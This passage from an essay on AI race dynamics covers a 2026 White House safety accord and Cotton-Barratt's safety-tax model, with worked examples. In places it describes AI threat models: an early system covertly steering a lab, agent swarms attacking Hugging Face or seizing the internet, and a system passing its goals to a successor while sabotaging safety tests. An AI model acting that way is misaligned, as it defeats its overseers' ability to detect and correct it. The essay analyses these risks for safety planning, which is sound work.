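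Amodei's approach risks less of that lead, while Lifland's would do more to find out whether China is willing to stop. Amodei's looks much better if most of the benefit of extra time comes in the first few months. But if a slowdown has to last years to be valuable, one that ends whenever a rival gets close can't last long enough.

### What governments have agreed to

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of the main American AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Amodei says the accord also advocates steps similar to the embedded evaluators he had proposed.

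Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* points out that the accord creates no legally binding rules, so a company that breaks its word may face embarrassment but no legal penalty. Audits and board oversight don't limit how fast a company may develop AI, but they could make a later limit easier to enforce, since auditors already working inside a company are well placed to check compliance. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force.

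Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, is more sceptical and sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." On that view, the accord lets companies reassure the public without slowing down. Its effect on race intensity will depend on whether an auditor can delay a model's release when a competitor is about to release one.

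The United States has also taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. A hotline could stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but it wouldn't oblige either country to slow down, open its data centres to inspectors or share its safety methods. It would do more to prevent the kind of miscalculation that Sarah Kreps fears than to reduce the temptation to cut corners. If both governments reported incidents honestly, though, their views of the danger might move closer together, which seems to be necessary for restraint in the RAND model.

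### Whether the pressure is easing

The most hopeful interpretation of these events is that fear of disaster has begun to outweigh the desire to win. Besides asking others to slow down, Anthropic delayed a training run, let in outside evaluators and moved staff to safety work, all without waiting for its rivals. A company under overwhelming pressure would find it hard to do any of this. But one company's restraint is weak evidence about the whole industry, and the rivals who agreed with Amodei in September gave up little by doing so.

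A more sceptical interpretation is that the leaders want to stay ahead. Amodei says openly that coordinated pacing should preserve both the companies' commercial advantage and the American lead. A speed limit for everyone would also make it harder for a follower to overtake Anthropic. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to lead a "race to the top" on safety, and that this encourages other companies to join both races. Amodei denies that the "race to the top" means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, though he concedes that the strategy works better for the company in front.

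Wanting to keep a lead explains the export controls better than it explains the delay. A company that cared only about its position would ask for a limit on everyone and keep training until it got one. The announcement came less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut, when the company had already sold its shares but still had new shareholders to satisfy, so the timing doesn't establish the company's motive.

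The evidence best fits a third possibility, that the pressure is so strong that companies want someone else to restrain them all. In Gan's model, labs would accept a month's delay as a group, but each would refuse it alone. Amodei similarly asks for a law that would let the government block dangerous models and limit how quickly companies use AI to improve AI, while the steps Anthropic takes on its own are much smaller. Its 14-day wait, for example, is less than a quarter of the shortest period he wants the law to require.

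A company can therefore be sincere in calling for outside restraint even while the race is intensifying. But the call may commit it to little, since a company can endorse a law it expects never to pass. Anthropic's next training run may provide better evidence, because Amodei says the company will postpone it again if necessary. That promise will be hardest to keep if a rival releases a stronger model first.

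## Whether the strongest pressure coincides with the greatest danger

Competitors may give up the most safety before or after the period when they are most likely to cause a disaster. Danger depends on the gap between the safety work a system needs and the work its developer is willing to do, and race intensity affects only the developer's willingness. A rushed system that needs few precautions can therefore be safer than a carefully developed one that needs years of safety work.

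*Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* summarises a model by Robert Trager, Nicholas Emery-Xu and a co-author in which every dollar a developer spends on safety is a dollar less for keeping up with rivals. But companies also have commercial reasons to invest in safety. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* gives the example of protecting their brand, and adds that awareness of the risks influences how far governments intervene. A company might therefore spend more on safety after a public accident even if the race was as intense as before.

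### How much safety a system needs

The safety tax is the extra cost or delay of building a system safely rather than as fast as possible. In *AI safety tax dynamics*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2024) asks when this tax will be highest for AI. He measures it as the ratio of safety spending to capability spending, so a developer paying a 10 percent tax spends 10 cents on safety for every dollar on capability.

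*Safety tax functions*, a companion post, explains why the safety tax on a dangerous technology usually rises and then falls. A technology that can't do much needs little protection, and a fully mature one needs only routine precautions because researchers have nothing left to discover about making it safe. In between, developers have to research which precautions work as well as implement them. The tax could have several peaks, or none if researchers finish the safety work early.

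The height of the peak in required safety spending matters most. If developers never had to spend more than 0.1 percent as much on safety as on capability, they could manage fairly easily, but if they had to spend a thousand times as much on safety as on capability, they would need very serious coordination. A sudden peak is harder to deal with than a gradual one, because after a large jump in capability almost all further work might have to go into safety for a while.

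Any level of spending on safety leaves some risk. When people understand a problem well, a little extra spending can make a risky technology very safe. But nobody knows how hard AI safety is, so making a disaster very unlikely could cost many times as much as making it fairly unlikely.

### Why the need might peak in the middle

Cotton-Barratt thinks the tax is low for early AGI, meaning systems about as good as people at research and strategic planning. Such a system would struggle to build its own power base. It might work with a crime syndicate, but it isn't clear that this would be more dangerous than criminals using AI themselves. It would also struggle to set up a leading AI laboratory in secret, even with hacked computers, because this would require vast computing power and a large organisation. It could try to steer a real laboratory from within, but the staff could look for signs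 of this and would control the hardware.

Cotton-Barratt considers only existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or its whole future. An early system could still do serious damage, and protecting against people who use it to make weapons might be expensive. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 are so far consistent with his view, since they did little damage. But if Amodei is right that a similar swarm might soon be able to take over much of the internet, systems may be able to gather computing power for themselves sooner than Cotton-Barratt expected.

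The tax would be highest for mild to moderate superintelligence, because these systems could do far more harm than earlier ones and developers would still be working out how to control them. By the time developers approached strong superintelligence, they would have had a lot of practice, and moderately superintelligent systems would have worked out much of the theory. Cotton-Barratt thinks there must be some way to build a mind that reliably thinks in safe and useful ways, even if the first such minds need heavy supervision. A new kind of AI could make some earlier methods obsolete, but he expects some general lessons to carry over.

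Uneven automation makes the middle period worse. Before it, people do much of the research, so no field can get far ahead of the others. After it, AI can do every kind of research well, and progress in each field depends largely on how much computing power people give it. In the middle, AI may be superhuman in some fields and much weaker in others. Suppose a developer pays a 10 percent safety tax, and AI then makes capability research ten times as productive but safety research only twice as productive. To keep the same balance, the developer would have to raise the tax to 50 percent. If the speed-ups were reversed, a 2 percent tax would be enough.

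Cotton-Barratt gives two reasons to expect AI to take over capability research before safety research. Capability is easier to measure, so developers can more easily train AI to improve it. Safety research may also require what he calls philosophical competence, the ability to judge which directions are safer when no simple test can settle the question. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* also describes much safety work as hard to check, and raises the concern that companies might not prioritise the skills this work needs. It expects safety to require little extra effort eventually, although at some stages it could take ten times as much effort as capability.

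Cotton-Barratt says he isn't very confident in this account and offers it because "it seems better to be wrong than vague". He especially invites disagreement from people who think the peak is elsewhere.

### An example with three periods

The table is only an illustration. It assumes that without rivals, a developer would spend 30 percent as much on safety as on capability. Race intensity is the number of percentage points it gives up to compete:

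| Period | Given up | Still spent | Needed | Unmet need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First transformative AI | 25 | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Mild to moderate superintelligence | 15 | 15 | 40 | 25 |
| Strong superintelligence | 10 | 20 | 12 | 0 |

The race is most intense when the first transformative AI arrives, but the unmet need is more than eight times as large during mild to moderate superintelligence. If developers instead gave up 28 points in that middle period, they would spend only 2 percent and leave an unmet need of 38, so intensity and danger would peak in the same period.

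If Cotton-Barratt is right about what systems need, an early peak in race intensity is less dangerous than a late one, because developers would cut the most corners when there is the most room for error.

Ending the race wouldn't always end the danger. Without rivals, the developer in the table would still commit only 30 percent in the middle period, when it needs 40 percent. It might not realise how much it needs, or it might be unwilling to commit that much.

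Cheaper safety could also shrink the unmet need, even if the pressure stayed the same. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* suggests using expensive, very safe systems only for the fewer than 1 percent of tasks that could lead to a catastrophe. If those systems cost 20 times as much to run and did 1 percent of the work, the total bill would rise by 19 percent. This approach is promising for ordinary commercial work, but it may save less in automated AI research, where a large share of the tasks could affect how the next system behaves.

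### Harm that early systems could pass on

An early system could do lasting harm without seizing power. If it helped to train its successor, it could pass on its own goals or weaken the tests meant to detect them, much as Agent-4 appears to sabotage safety research in *AI 2027*. The developer would make its fatal mistake with a system of roughly human ability, but the disaster would not come until a later system was powerful enough to cause it.

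Cotton-Barratt answers in the post that such a system would have to know far more than the laboratory's staff about what was going on. This is convincing as long as people understand and check most of what their AI does. It becomes less convincing as AI writes more of the code and does more of the research, because the system can gain that advantage by doing work that nobody has time to read.

Redwood Research gives another reason to worry about early systems. It expects developers eventually to let AI do almost all the work of building and aligning its successors, and recommends handing this work over to systems no more capable than top human experts, because smarter ones would be harder to align. Developers would then have to be surest of an AI's loyalty at about the capability level where Cotton-Barratt thinks the tax is low.

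In the three-period example, raising the need at the first transformative AI from 8 to 35 percent would leave 30 points unmet, so danger and race intensity would both peak early. Cotton-Barratt accepts part of the objection, saying that safety work on early AGI must continue and cannot be done later. But for the early period to be the most dangerous in this example, the need there would have to rise above 30 percent, so he would have to be wrong by a wide margin.

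### Whether later systems will have the judgment

The fall in the tax at the end depends on AI becoming good at safety research. In a comment below the post, Will Aldred doubts that it will. He gives superintelligence a 30 or 40 percent chance of having enough philosophical competence to avoid an existential catastrophe, assuming it does what its users intend and developers make no special effort to improve its judgment. His evidence includes OpenAI's o1, which improved most in subjects with clear right answers, such as calculus, and much less in free-form writing. Philosophy has even fewer agreed answers for developers to train on.

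Cotton-Barratt replied that strong superintelligence needs only a weak form of this competence, the ability to reason well about factual questions whose answers nobody can yet test directly. One such question is whether a proposed AI would do something that well-informed people would consider terrible. He expects this ability to be useful in many tasks and thinks mildly superintelligent systems would probably recognise that. Developers could also train for it by giving AI practice questions whose answers they know but the AI doesn't. He makes no such claim about purely philosophical questions, such as what makes something good, and he doesn't claim that the weak form would be enough to build an AI that could safely rule.

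Aldred objected that an AI could reason brilliantly about untestable questions in physics and still misjudge what people would find terrible. Cotton-Barratt agreed that training could produce such a narrow skill, but thought an AI that was good at several such subjects without training in them would probably have the general skill too. He admitted that he hadn't thought about this for long.

He also argued that if developers keep AI doing roughly what they intend until it acquires this judgment, a later failure accounts for only a small part of the total risk. That argument applies to strong superintelligence but not to the period before, when AI may be improving its successors without the judgment to do it safely. If Aldred is right, the tax stays high for longer and may never fall, so the greatest danger could come later than Cotton-Barratt expects but would be no more likely to come early.

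Sarah Kreps thinks the ambiguous period before AGI is the most dangerous. Her view is consistent with the points above because she is concerned with war between states that misjudge each other, not with AI that escapes control.

### When to spend a lead

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith uses "burning a lead" to mean slowing down to work on safety while ahead. He points out that this slowdown can last only as long as the lead, which may not be long. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025), the plan that relies on a leading company gives it two to nine months, while the plan that relies on strong international cooperation allows ten years.

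Suppose a developer has a six-month lead, and that each month of extra safety work would lower the chance of disaster by 1 percentage point now or by 3 points during mild to moderate superintelligence. Spending the whole lead now lowers the risk by 6 points. Saving it lowers the risk by 14.4 points on average if the developer has an 80 percent chance of still having the lead later, and by 3.6 points if the chance is 20 percent. In this example, the developer should save the lead if the chance of keeping it is more than one in three.

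A developer that saves its lead for later can lose it if rivals copy its methods, steal its models or buy more chips. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain uses its lead late and needs the government's help to regain it. Using some of the lead early to improve security can be worthwhile even for a developer that wants to save most of it, because better security makes theft less likely.

*Safety tax functions* notes that researchers may be unable to begin some kinds of safety work until AI reaches a certain level, while other kinds take a long time to think through. The slower work has to start early. Cotton-Barratt wants governments to prepare early for an agreement to accept a high safety tax later, and wants developers to speed up uses of AI that could help with safety or coordination. A company can support both without using up much of its lead.

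Even in the middle period, a developer has to decide how much of its lead to use before handing safety work over to AI. Redwood Research thinks people would need at least a few months to make AI trustworthy enough for the handover. If they succeeded, it tentatively puts the chance that the AI could then manage the risks with about a month's lead at more than 90 percent. On those figures, a developer should use most of a short lead before the handover. But Redwood Research also expects developers to be unsure how much time the AI will need afterwards, so a developer that uses nearly all of its lead beforehand risks leaving the AI too little time.

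The value of slowing down depends on how much each extra month lowers the risk, so the most dangerous moment isn't necessarily the best time to do it. Carlsmith takes this point from Bostrom's work on the interests of people alive today. A month that lowers a 40 percent risk by half a point is worth less than one that cuts a 5 percent risk to 3 percent. Carlsmith also gives a reason to slow down earlier. If AI makes biological weapons easier to build, the world may become more dangerous while a developer waits, which would make a late pause riskier.

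A developer may not know which period it is in, because AI can be superhuman at mathematics before it is good at strategy. Carlsmith therefore prefers a series of decisions to one long pause. At each new level of capability, developers would have to meet a safety standard before going further, and could adjust that standard if less careful rivals were catching up. A developer with a six-month lead could spend a few weeks at one level, keep the rest of its lead, and decide again after testing the next system.
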